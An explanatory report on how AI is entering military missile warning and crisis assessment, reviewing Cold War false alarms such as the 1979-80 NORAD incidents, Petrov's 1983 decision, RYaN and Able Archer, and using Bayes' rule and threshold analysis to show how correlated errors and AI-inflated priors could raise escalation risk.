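# Artificial intelligence in military early warning and crisis assessment: escalation risks and shared principles

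## How warnings and crisis assessments are made, and where AI enters

Early warning means detecting an attack under way, or signs that a rival is preparing one, in time to respond. Crisis assessment is officials' judgement during a confrontation about what a rival is doing, what it intends and what it will do next. Armed forces have relied on computers for warning since the Cold War. They and intelligence services now use, or plan to use, artificial intelligence (AI) to sort sensor data, combine reports, forecast conflict and summarise intelligence. A wrong or misread assessment can lead a state to raise its alert level or to strike, and its rival to respond. Whether AI makes that more or less likely depends a good deal on where in the process it is used.

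Warnings fail in two ways. A false alarm is a warning of an attack or hostile intention that does not exist. The best-known one occurred in the Soviet Union in 1983, but the United States has had them too. On 3 October 1979, a radar at Mount Hebo, Oregon, registered an object in space as a submarine-launched missile, and officers convened a conference to assess the threat, according to the National Security Archive's *New Information on False Missile Alerts and Threat Assessment Conference Calls, 1977-1980*. A missed warning is the failure to report a real attack or hostile intention, as when an operator dismisses a missile's track as sun glare.

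Escalation is a rise in the level of a conflict. A state that responds to a border skirmish by bombing airfields has escalated deliberately. Inadvertent escalation happens when a state raises the level of a conflict without meaning to. For example, a government might scatter its bombers only to protect them, and its rival might mistake this for the start of an attack and put its own missiles on alert.

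### From sensor to president

The American system is the best documented, but the main public source is a 2011 instruction on missile warning from US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which is responsible for American nuclear forces. STRATCOM later released the instruction with parts blacked out. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, cautions that newer procedures may have replaced it but thinks the basic design still holds.

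The first sign of a launch is heat from the rocket motor's plume, which satellites of the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS) detect. Crews at Buckley Space Force Base in Colorado process the data, using new software since September 2025 (Space Operations Command, 2025). STRATCOM divides the work into detection (picking the event out of background such as the aurora, solar glare and interference), discrimination (working out from its direction and location whether it threatens anyone who matters to the United States) and notification (passing the result to command centres). Staff can adjust the system's sensitivity. A higher setting catches more real launches but also more noise, and STRATCOM concedes in its instruction that staff can never eliminate anomalous reports.

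STRATCOM balances speed against the risk of false reports differently depending on who receives the warning. For forces within reach of short-range missiles, commanders have chosen speed and knowingly accept more false reports. Hayes finds that avoiding false reports takes priority in warnings to the president, with an insistence throughout on "unambiguous" information, which he thinks is seldom available in practice. The two warning streams share satellites and ground stations, so a fault in one can affect the other. In peacetime, an operator in the regional system must take two separate actions to release a report, but in a crisis or war the site commander may drop the second.

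The next step is fusion, the combining of sources. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025), American practice calls for "dual phenomenology", which means that two independent sources working on different physical principles, usually infrared satellites and radar, should both register the attack. A fault that causes a false reading in an infrared sensor is unlikely to cause one in a radar in the same way. Waiting for both sources takes longer, because a radar cannot confirm a missile until the missile has climbed into view.

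Analysts and commanders then judge what the tracks mean. For North America, the commander of NORAD, the joint US-Canadian aerospace command, makes that judgement. It draws on geopolitical context as well as sensor readings. A NORAD officer told Canadian legislators, in testimony reproduced by openparliament.ca, that his staff look at the geopolitical situation around launches "every single day".

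If the duty officers cannot dismiss the event, they call a conference. According to a declassified record in the National Security Archive, American sensors detected Soviet launches from the Kuril Islands one evening in March during the Cold War. Such launches were not unusual, but the projected impact area of one missile included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Bomber command changed its readiness at 21:30. At 21:32 the Pentagon's command centre convened a threat assessment conference, and the airborne command post began to roll. Five minutes later the officers established that both missiles had come down in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East, and ended the call. The sensors had detected real missiles, but the estimate of where they were going was wrong. Before it was corrected, American forces had already moved in ways that a Soviet observer might have noticed.

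If the threat had still seemed credible, the president would have joined the call. Under the current procedure, according to the Congressional Research Service, the defense secretary and senior officers, including the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, give the president an assessment of the attack and explain the options. The president alone decides. *All the King’s Weapons* (Knight-Boyle 2025) traces this "sole authority" to 1948 and notes that the Pentagon reaffirmed it in 2024. Neither Congress nor the military can overrule the president's order.

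### The time available

Warning of an attack under way leaves only minutes to respond. A long-range missile from Russia would take around 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast might take half that. Outside estimates of how that time would be divided vary, partly because they count different things. Bruce Blair, a specialist on nuclear command interviewed by Ideastream Public Media (2017), said a warning team in Colorado would have up to three minutes to decide whether the missile was real, and the president would then have about one minute to choose. The Congressional Research Service cites analysts who allow the president less than ten minutes to absorb the information, review the options and decide. *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions* (Higgins, 2025) puts the time to decide on retaliation at potentially under 20 minutes.

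The deadline also applies only if a president wants to launch before the incoming warheads land. American missile submarines might survive an attack, and bombers can take off early, so a president can wait. An Institute for Defense Analyses study makes the same point but adds that waiting could leave the country worse off in certain circumstances.

Warning of preparations covers a longer period, from weeks down to hours. It relies on different evidence, such as mobile launchers leaving their garrisons, submarines putting to sea, intercepted orders or an agent's report. STRATCOM calls this "strategic warning" and expects it mostly from intelligence sources, but its definition runs from "minutes" to longer than days, and Hayes complains that it mixes two different things. The distinction matters because a radar track can be checked against a satellite within minutes, whereas a column of trucks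 leaving a base may mean an exercise, a bluff or a war, and more sensors will not necessarily show which.

Crisis assessment has no fixed deadline. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025) points out that leaders may have days or weeks to deliberate, though events may also force a judgement overnight. They must judge a rival's intentions, which no instrument measures. That judgement affects how officers interpret warnings. Officers who believe that a rival is about to strike will find an ambiguous track more credible than officers who believe the crisis is easing. An error in a week-old intelligence assessment can therefore affect the judgement made in three minutes at the warning centre.

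### Four kinds of AI

Classifiers of sensor data take in measurements and put out a label, such as "missile" or "not a missile". The best-documented example for missile warning is a filter that Northrop Grumman was building for SBIRS in 2024, False Track Reduction Using Machine Learning. The need was plain enough. Sodders (2023), in *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development*, a Space Force news release, reported more than 6,500 potential missile events a month and some 1,200 false alarms for every real event. (The figures need care. If the 6,500 include the false alarms, only five or six real launches a month remain, whereas Hayes gives six to 20 missiles for one quiet shift at Buckley. The two presumably count different things.)

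The filter compares dozens of features of each track, including motion, speed and altitude, with logs of past operations. In a proof-of-concept study on more than 100,000 tracks, it removed 80 per cent of the false ones and discarded no real event. At a ratio of 1,200 false tracks to one real launch, that would still leave 240 false tracks for each launch. Sodders does not report what share of the tracks were real, so the study may provide only limited evidence that the filter rarely discards real events. If the share matched the operational ratio, the study contained only about 83 real events per 100,000 tracks. Zero misses in 83 cases is compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true miss rate of up to about 3.5 per cent. A study with more real launches would support a stronger claim.

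It also matters whether operators still see the tracks that the filter rejects. The Space Force described a reduction in the false events that reach operators, which suggests that rejected tracks would be withheld. But John Stengel, the Northrop Grumman director in charge, told C4ISRNET in January 2024 that the system would mark a doubtful track and still show it to the operator, who would decide. This would let the operator catch the filter's mistakes, which would not be possible if the tracks were withheld.

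A classifier typically errs when an object is unlike anything in its training data. Stengel acknowledged that engineers must add each new foreign weapon to the training scenarios, and Higgins notes that there are no real data from a nuclear war to train on. Classifiers also analyse images. The Pentagon's Project Maven uses them to sift drone and satellite footage, which is more relevant to warning of attack preparations than to detecting missiles in flight. The Brennan Center warns that military AI can both misidentify civilians as targets and overlook real threats.

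Fusion software combines the output of many sensors and reports into one picture, often with alerts. In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, asked companies to propose such a system, the Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine. It is meant to combine live video, satellite imagery, radar, other sensor feeds and classified intelligence reports, and to show results within five seconds of data arriving, preferably within two, according to Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026). ExecutiveGov's *DOW Seeks AI Tools to Track Space & Missile Threats* (2026) adds that the office wants the system to tell apart closely spaced objects even when the data are degraded. Its alerts should carry confidence scores and serve three arrangements: an analyst who approves each step, a person who supervises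 and can intervene, or a fully automated workflow. Proposals were due on 24 September 2026, so the system was still at the planning stage.

A confidence score helps only if it is well calibrated, meaning that events happen about as often as the stated probabilities predict. Of a hundred alerts scored at 90 per cent, about ninety should turn out to be right. The typical error of fusion software is to count the same evidence twice, which makes its scores poorly calibrated. STRATCOM's instruction calls a simple version of this error a "double release", in which one station reports one missile under two track numbers. A version that is harder to spot is shared error, in which a fault makes several sensors or models wrong together, so their agreement is weak evidence. If a satellite image and an intelligence report both rely on the same mistaken location, software that treats them as independent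 will raise its confidence score when it should not.

Statistical conflict models use tables of past battle deaths, protests, economic figures and news reports coded as events to estimate the probability of fighting, or the expected number of deaths, in a country or district over the coming months. Forecasts on this timescale may help decide where analysts should look, but they cannot warn of a missile in flight. The models typically err by projecting the recent past forward, so they tend to do well where people are already fighting and to miss wars that break out in places that had been peaceful.

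Large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on text, take in documents and questions and write answers, summaries and recommendations. Defense One's *Pentagon to build AI for war planning in Europe and Asia* (2025) reports that in March 2025 the Pentagon hired the company Scale AI to build Thunderforge, a prototype that would use LLMs and simulations to help commanders in Europe and the Indo-Pacific plan campaigns and anticipate threats. The typical error of LLMs is fluent text that does not match its sources. If an analyst writes that a brigade has left its barracks, "probably" for an annual exercise, a summary that mentions only the departure is accurate word for word but badly misleading. Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, judged the LLMs of September 2025 too brittle, skewed and opaque for intelligence analysis that supports nuclear decisions.

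### What is in use, and what is only inferred

It is unclear whether the Northrop Grumman filter entered service. The Space Force planned to accept it in early 2025, and Reim, in *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%*, also expected operational use that year, but no announcement has surfaced that crews now use it. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, calls the existing warning systems "semi-automated" and still describes the filter as something the company was developing in 2024.

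Most of the Pentagon's AI effort is outside nuclear systems. Scharre and Depp, two analysts who wrote on AI and nuclear stability in 2024, told the magazine War on the Rocks in June 2026 that nuclear uses of AI were "clearly taking a back seat". Some nuclear work continued, for instance on the cybersecurity of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the sensors, networks, staff and procedures that warn of nuclear attack and carry nuclear orders. But the department was concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, and had used AI for intelligence and planning in the war with Iran. If they are right, AI is entering crisis assessment and warning of preparations for attack sooner than the missile-warning chain.

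Shanahan went further in September 2025 and wrote that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems. This is hard to reconcile with the filter, since the Congressional Research Service lists SBIRS among the elements of American NC3 and the Space Force was paying for machine learning to run on SBIRS data. Perhaps he meant only software that advises on nuclear use or transmits orders. His argument that AI can influence nuclear decisions indirectly is stronger. An LLM summary, or a classifier's reading of a satellite image, can shape an intelligence assessment that later shapes a nuclear briefing, and the people in the briefing may not know that AI was involved. He wants analysts to disclose such use. Pledges of human control over nuclear weapons do not by themselves solve this problem, since a person can have full control of a decision and still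 be misinformed about the facts.

The United States keeps the performance of its warning chain secret. STRATCOM redacted its ten measures of effectiveness before releasing the instruction, and no current public figures show how many events crews detect and dismiss each day. Hayes writes that AI applications "no doubt" supplement today's system, which is a reasonable but unconfirmed supposition.

There is even less evidence about Russia and China. Shanahan's statement covers both, but a lack of evidence means little when governments disclose so little about their warning procedures. He adds that nuclear systems are less clearly separated from the conventional ones around them in some other nuclear-armed states than in the United States, but he does not name those states. Russia and China both operate missile-warning sensors and must have their own trouble with false tracks, so their engineers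 may have tried machine learning on the problem, though this is a guess.

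## Past false alarms and misread warnings

Most public evidence about failures in warning systems dates from the Cold War, because governments keep the performance of today's systems secret. The American record is the fullest because Congress investigated a run of false alarms in 1979 and 1980. The incidents show where errors enter a warning chain and what exposes them, although none of the computers involved used machine learning.

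### American alerts in 1979 and 1980

US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) described three levels of emergency call in their report *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*. Duty officers hold a missile display conference to evaluate what the sensors have picked up. A threat assessment conference brings in more senior people and begins measures to protect American forces. A missile attack conference brings in the president.

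In 1979 officers held 1,544 routine missile display conferences and another 78 to evaluate detections that might threaten North America. In the first half of 1980 they held 2,159 and 69 respectively. Over those eighteen months they convened only four threat assessment conferences, roughly one for every 37 possible threats, and they had never convened a missile attack conference.

Two of the four incidents began with real objects. In October 1979 the Mount Hebo radar detected an old rocket body about to fall out of orbit, and in March 1980 Soviet crews fired missiles from the Kuril Islands during training. The other two, on 9 November 1979 and 3 June 1980, began inside NORAD's computers.

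In the November case, screens at NORAD, the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, showed a mass Soviet attack. The press reported that someone had loaded an exercise tape by mistake, and the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* still gives that explanation. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this a distortion. NORAD was testing its new computers with software that simulated an attack, and the simulated data somehow passed into the live warning display. After four months of tests, NORAD's commander wrote in a letter released by the National Security Archive that his staff could not reproduce the failure. He left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

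Staff exposed the error by checking with the radar sites, which had detected no missiles. Officers were also sceptical from the start because relations with Moscow were fairly calm, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists. The alarm lasted six minutes, according to Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip*. Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not aboard. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for tests, but the request failed for lack of funds. After the false alarm, it installed an off-site test facility at a cost of $16 million, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) by GAO, the congressional audit agency.

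A faulty 46-cent chip caused the June 1980 false alarm. NORAD continuously sent filler messages to the other command posts to check that the lines worked. These had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. When the chip failed in the device that assembled the messages, it began replacing some of the zeros with 2s at random.

At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, SAC's screen showed two missiles launched from submarines, and eighteen seconds later it showed more. SAC officers telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. SAC's duty officer still sent the bomber crews to their aircraft to start engines, as his instructions required on any indication of attack. Defense Secretary Harold Brown's memo to President Carter, *False Missile Alert* (Department of Defense, 1980), describes the rest of the sequence. Six minutes after the first false display,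 SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles. After twelve minutes the Pentagon's screen showed 200, and then 220 land-based missiles that had supposedly landed. Officers closed the threat assessment conference 32 minutes after the start, and SAC stood down a minute later.

Hart and Goldwater found that all the command posts had concluded within minutes that the data were false, because no sensor had detected a missile, the numbers followed no sequence that a real attack would produce, and different command posts were seeing different numbers. The last two clues would have been of little use in November 1979, when the false data came from a simulation designed to look like an attack and appeared on all the screens at once. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, write that errors by current AI often take the form of "plausible but false outputs rather than obvious failures".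 If so, a false alarm caused by AI might look more like the one in 1979.

Precautions also continued after the officers knew the warning was false. The Pentagon's duty officer convened the threat assessment conference on 3 June partly to end the incident by making sure everyone knew there was no threat. But such a conference automatically triggered other procedures. The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD had confirmed there was no attack, and stayed up for several hours.

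Three days later NORAD ran the same equipment again to find the fault, and the false warnings returned. A software change meant to catch them did not work, and SAC's crews started their engines a second time, in an alert that lasted 17 minutes. NORAD then changed the format of the filler messages and installed a display of what it was sending out, which it previously could not see. New instructions required SAC's duty officer, under most conditions, to compare NORAD's warning with data directly from the sensors.

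Brown also told Carter that he was determined not to let repeated false alarms cause officers to ignore a real warning. Hart and Goldwater asked whether controllers busy tracing stray data could have dealt with a real attack that followed it, but nobody tested this in 1980.

The alarms also worried the Soviet government. Five days after the November alarm, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger". The United States replied that his message was "inaccurate and unacceptable". It is unclear whether Soviet intelligence noticed the American alert as it happened or learned of it from newspapers. In June 1980 reporters asked the Pentagon whether Soviet duty officers might see an American alert and raise their own, setting off a chain reaction. An unnamed official could say only that he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American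 ones.

### The Soviet satellite alarm and the Norwegian rocket

In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system misread sunlight on clouds and reported that the United States had launched five intercontinental missiles. The officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, judged the report false and did not pass it on as an attack. According to *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (Messmer, 2025), he did so because an American attack with only five missiles seemed unlikely and because he knew that the system was new and had seen little testing.

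By most accounts, Petrov decided within minutes, before ground radar could have confirmed or ruled out an attack. He relied on his idea of how an attack would begin, whereas the Americans had caught their errors by comparing one sensor with another. His idea was reasonable, but it would have led him to dismiss a real attack that opened with a few missiles. The story depends largely on recollections that appeared after the Soviet Union collapsed, and it is much less well documented than the NORAD incidents.

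On 25 January 1995 Russian radar detected a research rocket climbing from the Norwegian coast with instruments to study the northern lights. Early in its flight, it resembled a missile fired from a submarine. The radar was working properly, but its crews had not received the notice of the launch that Norway had sent to Moscow weeks before. The alert reached President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Within minutes, tracking showed that the rocket was heading away from Russia. How seriously Russian commanders took the alert remains disputed.

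### Project RYaN

RYaN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack", was a Soviet programme to detect preparations for a Western first strike. In 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, the Soviet security service, told his officers in a secret speech that their main objective was "not to miss" such preparations, according to the National Security Archive (2018). Under the programme, intelligence officers collected warning signs and a computer modelled the balance of power.

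The best account of the first part is *Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem* (Wolf, 1984), a record of talks in August 1984 between the KGB and the Stasi, the East German security service. It reports that the KGB had drawn up a long list of indicators. Selected officers working abroad under official cover received one or two collection tasks in each of five areas: politics, the military, the economy, civil defence and intelligence services. Their instructions set out when to report at once and what to cover in a monthly report. Reports went straight to the head of the KGB's foreign intelligence directorate as well as to the officers' usual superiors. The field units did not see the list itself, both for secrecy and to avoid boilerplate answers.

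These rules made it safer for an officer to send an alarming report than a reassuring one. An officer ordered "not to miss" an attack risked his career if he left out a sign that later proved important, but risked little by including one that proved empty. Officers also had to report something every month. Oleg Gordievsky, a senior KGB officer in London who spied for Britain, later said that because Moscow had asked for signs, his colleagues sent in ones they did not believe in. Moscow could then treat the reports as independent evidence for the fear that had led it to ask. It could also mistake a single NATO exercise for several events if several embassies reported it.

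Major General Shapkin, who led the KGB's side of the talks, saw part of the problem. He warned against being misled by the many Western measures that matched the list. He pointed out that about a third of the West's nuclear forces were always at high readiness, so a surprise attack would not necessarily set off every indicator. He wanted to keep only the indicators of measures that an attack would require. Until someone had shortened the list in that way, the number of indicators observed could neither prove that an attack was coming nor rule one out.

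The second part of RYaN was a computer model, which American documents call VRYAN. The main source, the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board's *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), describes a program meant to measure the relative strength of the two sides and warn when the Soviet Union had fallen so far behind that a pre-emptive Soviet strike might be justified. The model drew on more than 40,000 weighted elements, and the Board judged the Soviets "highly dependent" on it, according to passages quoted in Business Insider's *In the mid-1980s, the Soviet Union had a computer program that helped it decide when to launch a nuclear war*.

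A program of this kind is more dangerous than a faulty radar in one respect, because its errors are harder to detect. Other sensors can refute a false radar warning of missiles within minutes. A calculation that the Soviet Union had become dangerously weak could be wrong for years without any single observation exposing it, because the result depended on how the programmers weighted their data. Neither the weights nor the model's detailed results are public, so outsiders cannot tell how accurate it was or whether Soviet leaders would have acted on its results.

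It is also doubtful how much of RYaN worked by late 1983. Miles (2020), in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, argues that it was "nowhere near operational." The Stasi record supports him, showing that the KGB created a division to run the project only in July 1984 and a month later had only tentative names for its four planned sections. But Andropov had been putting pressure on officers abroad since 1981, which required neither computers nor a new division.

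Unredacted (2014), a National Security Archive blog, goes further. It finds a hint in the same papers that the services themselves doubted the "clear-headedness" of the project, and infers that RYaN increased the danger of war. This reads a lot into a phrase from a passage about training staff, and the argument from the reporting rules is better.

### How dangerous was Able Archer?

In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer 83, a command-post exercise in which headquarters staff practised the release of nuclear weapons. The exercise was annual, but the National Security Archive lists several features that set the 1983 one apart: new release procedures, a radio-silent airlift of 19,000 American soldiers to Europe and slips of the tongue in which staff called bomber sorties nuclear "strikes".

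The Soviet Union raised the alert level of its air forces in East Germany and Poland. According to American intelligence records described in Jones and Hoffman's *Newly Released Documents Shed Light on 1983 Nuclear War Scare with Soviets*, fighter-bombers in East Germany were on 24-hour alert, loaded with nuclear bombs, with "preparations for the immediate use of nuclear weapons".

American analysts concluded in 1984 that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of imminent war and that their statements to the contrary were propaganda. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board rejected that judgement six years later. It believed that the fear had been genuine and that the United States might have unintentionally put relations "on a hair trigger". Miles disagrees and finds that Warsaw Pact observers watched NATO's Able Archer 83 exercise calmly. The National Security Archive disputes his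 view, citing Politburo-level warnings about the risk of war from NATO's exercises in autumn 1983, and says that senior Soviet figures feared a first strike "to varying degrees".

Some of this conflict disappears when the claim of an unusual military alert is separated from the claim that Soviet leaders came close to ordering a strike. Air units can load bombs as a precaution while the leadership expects nothing to happen, much as SAC crews started their engines in June 1980 while NORAD reported no launch. The evidence for the alert is fairly strong, but the evidence that leaders came close to ordering a strike is weak, because it mostly concerns their general fears rather than any decision they considered during the exercise.

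American officers in charge of Able Archer saw signs that Soviet forces were moving to a higher alert and did nothing in response. The Board thought this was the right decision, but that the officers had made it "out of instinct, not informed guidance", because nobody had told them what such signs might mean. It proposed that analysts estimate, for each main interpretation, the probability that it is correct and the harm of wrongly rejecting it. In 1984 an analyst could reasonably have thought that propaganda was the most likely explanation for Soviet behavior. The possibility that Soviet leaders were genuinely afraid would still have deserved attention, because treating frightened leaders as bluffing was the more harmful mistake.

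### Rejecting a correct system and trusting a wrong one

A crew can misjudge a threat even when its systems provide correct information. In July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. The US Navy's investigation supports a narrower claim, that the system's data showed the aircraft climbing while crew members reported that it was descending towards the ship.

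In Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down friendly aircraft, including a British Tornado that the system had classified as an incoming missile. Messmer notes that human operators were in the loop, but they had very little time and accepted the system's classifications.

Researchers call the first kind of error algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a machine's advice when the available evidence favoured accepting it. Automation bias is the reverse, following the advice when the evidence favoured rejecting it. The Patriot case counts as automation bias only if the crews had evidence against the classification and time to use it. Otherwise, the fault lay more with the system and its operating rules than with the crews' judgement. Either way, an order to trust the machine more might have saved the airliner but would not have saved the Tornado.

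### What near misses cannot settle

These cases cannot show how often nuclear war has been near, or what share of such crises would end badly, because every crisis on record ended without nuclear war. The records are also incomplete. Before June 1980, NORAD did not count how often its computers and communications equipment produced false data, and its spokesmen guessed two or three times a year. A six-second false alarm on 28 May 1980 did not become public until 2012, and no comparable Soviet figures are public.

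Even where the facts are well established, people disagree about the danger. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the June 1980 alarms had "in no way" brought the United States close to unleashing nuclear war, because trained people had caught the errors and the bombers needed many further orders before they could attack. GAO told Congress in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The political scientist Scott Sagan argued that the same false alarms could have turned out worse if a Soviet missile test had coincided with them or if relations had been tenser. His argument is plausible, but archives cannot confirm it because it concerns events that did not occur.

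Accounts of well-known false alarms also differ in their details. Robert Gates, later defense secretary, recounted that President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was woken at three in the morning and told that about 250 Soviet missiles had been launched. In a second call the number rose to 2,200, and Brzezinski was a minute from calling the president when he learned in a third call that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive dates the incident to November 1979, while Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980. The numbers fit June better, since Strategic Air Command's screen then showed 200 missiles and later 2,020, but the exercise tapes that Gates blamed were involved in the November alarm.

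The record is an even weaker guide to modern AI. In 1979 a test leaked into live data, and in 1980 a chip broke. Engineers could change the procedures and the message format afterwards. But a trained classifier can fail on unfamiliar input even when every component works. Messmer adds that such systems learn from peacetime data, which may not resemble the data of a nuclear crisis.

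## What probability and deterrence theory predict

An officer can use probability theory to estimate how likely a warning is to be real, provided that the officer knows how likely an attack was beforehand, how often the system detects real attacks and how often it raises false alarms. Past false alarms alone are not enough to make this estimate. Deterrence theory, the study of how states dissuade each other from attacking, applies once a rival sees the response to the warning and has to interpret it.

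### One warning, then two

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. For a warning of attack it reads:

P(A | W) = P(W | A) × P(A) / [P(W | A) × P(A) + P(W | no A) × P(no A)]

A stands for an attack, W for a warning, and the vertical bar means "given". P(A) is the prior, the probability of an attack before the warning arrived. It normally starts from the base rate, the frequency of such attacks. P(W | A) is the detection rate and P(W | no A) is the false-alarm rate. In words, the chance that a warning is right equals the number of right warnings divided by the number of all warnings.

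Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of an attack on any given day is 1 in 1,000,000. A satellite system detects 99 per cent of attacks and raises a false alarm on 1 in 10,000 days without an attack. Over a million days, there would be about one attack, which the satellites would almost certainly report, and about 100 false alarms. Although the system makes few mistakes, a warning would mean only about a 1 per cent chance of attack, because attacks are much rarer than false alarms.

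If a radar with the same detection and false-alarm rates is added and its errors are independent, a false alarm from the satellites does not make one from the radar more likely. Both would then raise false alarms on the same day only once in 100 million days, and warnings from both would mean about a 99 per cent chance of attack. This is the arithmetic behind the American rule that satellites and radar should both register an attack.

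But suppose the radar repeats half of the satellites' false alarms, perhaps because the same software processes both feeds. About 50 of the 100 false alarms would then appear to be confirmed, so two warnings would mean only about a 2 per cent chance of attack. Even if the radar repeated just one in a hundred of the false alarms, two warnings would mean only roughly a 50 per cent chance. For a 90 per cent chance, it would have to repeat no more than about one in 900.

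*Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* (Shaw, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes a safeguard called a "multi-model rule", under which several distinct AI models would vote on whether an attack is under way, so that one model's bias or hallucination could not cause a false warning alone. This works if the models err on different occasions. Three models trained on the same simulated attacks may well make the same mistake, and their unanimous vote would then provide little more evidence than one model's output.

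Intelligence reports raise the same problem. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (Blum and Paté-Cornell, 2018) presents a mathematical model to help an analyst decide when to alert a leader. The model uses a single variable for each source's truthfulness, however many signals the source supplies. Five reports from one agent therefore depend on the same variable, and the analyst does not count them as five confirmations.

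### How a judgement of intentions changes later warnings

In a crisis, an attack is more likely even before any warning arrives. If the prior probability of attack rises to 1 in 1,000 a day and the sensors stay the same, a single satellite warning means about a 91 per cent chance of attack. The table applies both priors to the invented example.

| Evidence | Chance of attack, prior 1 in 1,000,000 | Chance of attack, prior 1 in 1,000 |
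|---|---|---|
| Satellite warning alone | 1% | 91% |
| Satellite warning, and an independent radar confirms it | 99% | over 99.9% |
| Satellite warning, confirmed by a radar that repeats half of the satellites' false alarms | 2% | 95% |
| Satellite warning, but an independent radar detects nothing | 0.01% | 9% |

The bottom row is perhaps the most worrying. In calm times, a radar that detects nothing almost rules out an attack, much as checks with the radar sites did in 1979. In the crisis example, the same result still leaves about a one in eleven chance that missiles are on their way.

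The prior probability of an attack comes largely from crisis assessment, so an AI judgement of a rival's intentions changes how officers read every later sensor warning. An AI system might read a rival's troop movements and speeches and put the chance of an attack tomorrow at 1 in 1,000, when the true figure is still 1 in 1,000,000. Officers who accept that estimate will treat a satellite warning as 91 per cent likely to be true when it is only 1 per cent likely to be true. Better satellites would not correct this mistake, because it comes from the AI's estimate.

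Some analysts want AI to make judgements of this kind. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, Peters (2026) proposes that the Pentagon use it to model the decisions of Chinese leaders. He illustrates this with invented estimates of how China would respond if the United States destroyed a naval base on Hainan with conventional weapons. The model gives a 68 per cent chance of large conventional attacks on American bases, 20 per cent of no response, 10 per cent of a nuclear strike on Guam and 2 per cent of one on Hawaii. If an analyst took the combined 12 per cent chance of a nuclear strike as the prior, one warning from the invented satellites would raise the probability of nuclear attack to 99.9 per cent.

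Peters would make the model one input among several and leave decisions to people. He argues that if AI predicts an adversary's behaviour better than humans do, it would be irresponsible not to use it. But nobody has seen China respond to the loss of the Hainan base, so nobody can check whether AI predicts that response better, or whether the estimate of 12 per cent should have been 1 per cent. Human planners' guesses can't be checked either, though planners seldom state them so precisely. In *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025), Chernavskikh and Palayer of SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, suggest that AI may be good at predicting where a ballistic missile will land, which depends on physical laws, and bad at inferring thoughts and intentions from actions.

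What analysts believe about a country's intentions also affects what they expect it to do next. Blum and Paté-Cornell give the example of a country with a reactor and a small uranium-enrichment plant. An analyst who thinks the country wants energy independence and lacks the industry to make a weapon may expect the programme to end with the plant. One who thinks the country fears for its territory and has that industry will see the same plant as a step towards a bomb.

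Blum and Paté-Cornell applied their model to the weeks before Pearl Harbor in 1941 and found that the Japanese fleet's radio silence was considerable evidence, which analysts at the time misinterpreted. An AI system that summarises only the messages it receives would be poorly placed to notice when an absence of messages is evidence.

### Where to set the threshold

A warning system needs a threshold, the amount of evidence that triggers an alert. The American economist Thomas Schelling (1980) explained in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, that a system can mistake an attacking plane for a seagull, or a seagull for an attacking plane. Spending more on the system may reduce both errors, but for any given system, requiring less evidence before responding means fewer missed attacks and more false alarms.

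The right threshold depends on what each error would cost. Schelling's analysis leads to a simple condition for holding back, in which P is the probability of attack:

P / (1 − P) < cost of acting on a false alarm / cost of ignoring a real attack

If ignoring a real attack would be twenty times as bad as acting on a false alarm, a state should act once the probability of an attack passes about 5 per cent. If acting on a false alarm would be twenty times as bad, the threshold rises to about 95 per cent. Starting a bomber's engines needlessly wastes some fuel and interrupts the crew's sleep, so even a 1 per cent chance of attack may justify the order. Launching missiles needlessly starts a nuclear war, so retaliation has a much higher threshold than precautions. A low threshold for precautions makes sense for each state on its own, but it means that rivals will see many alerts that began with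 weak evidence.

Blum and Paté-Cornell count a warning as missed if it arrives too late for the planned response. Their analyst must repeatedly choose between alerting now and waiting for another signal, which might show that the alert is unnecessary. If a president has a few minutes, waiting for an independent radar is worthwhile because, in the invented example, its reading changes the estimated chance of attack from 1 per cent to either 99 per cent or 0.01 per cent.

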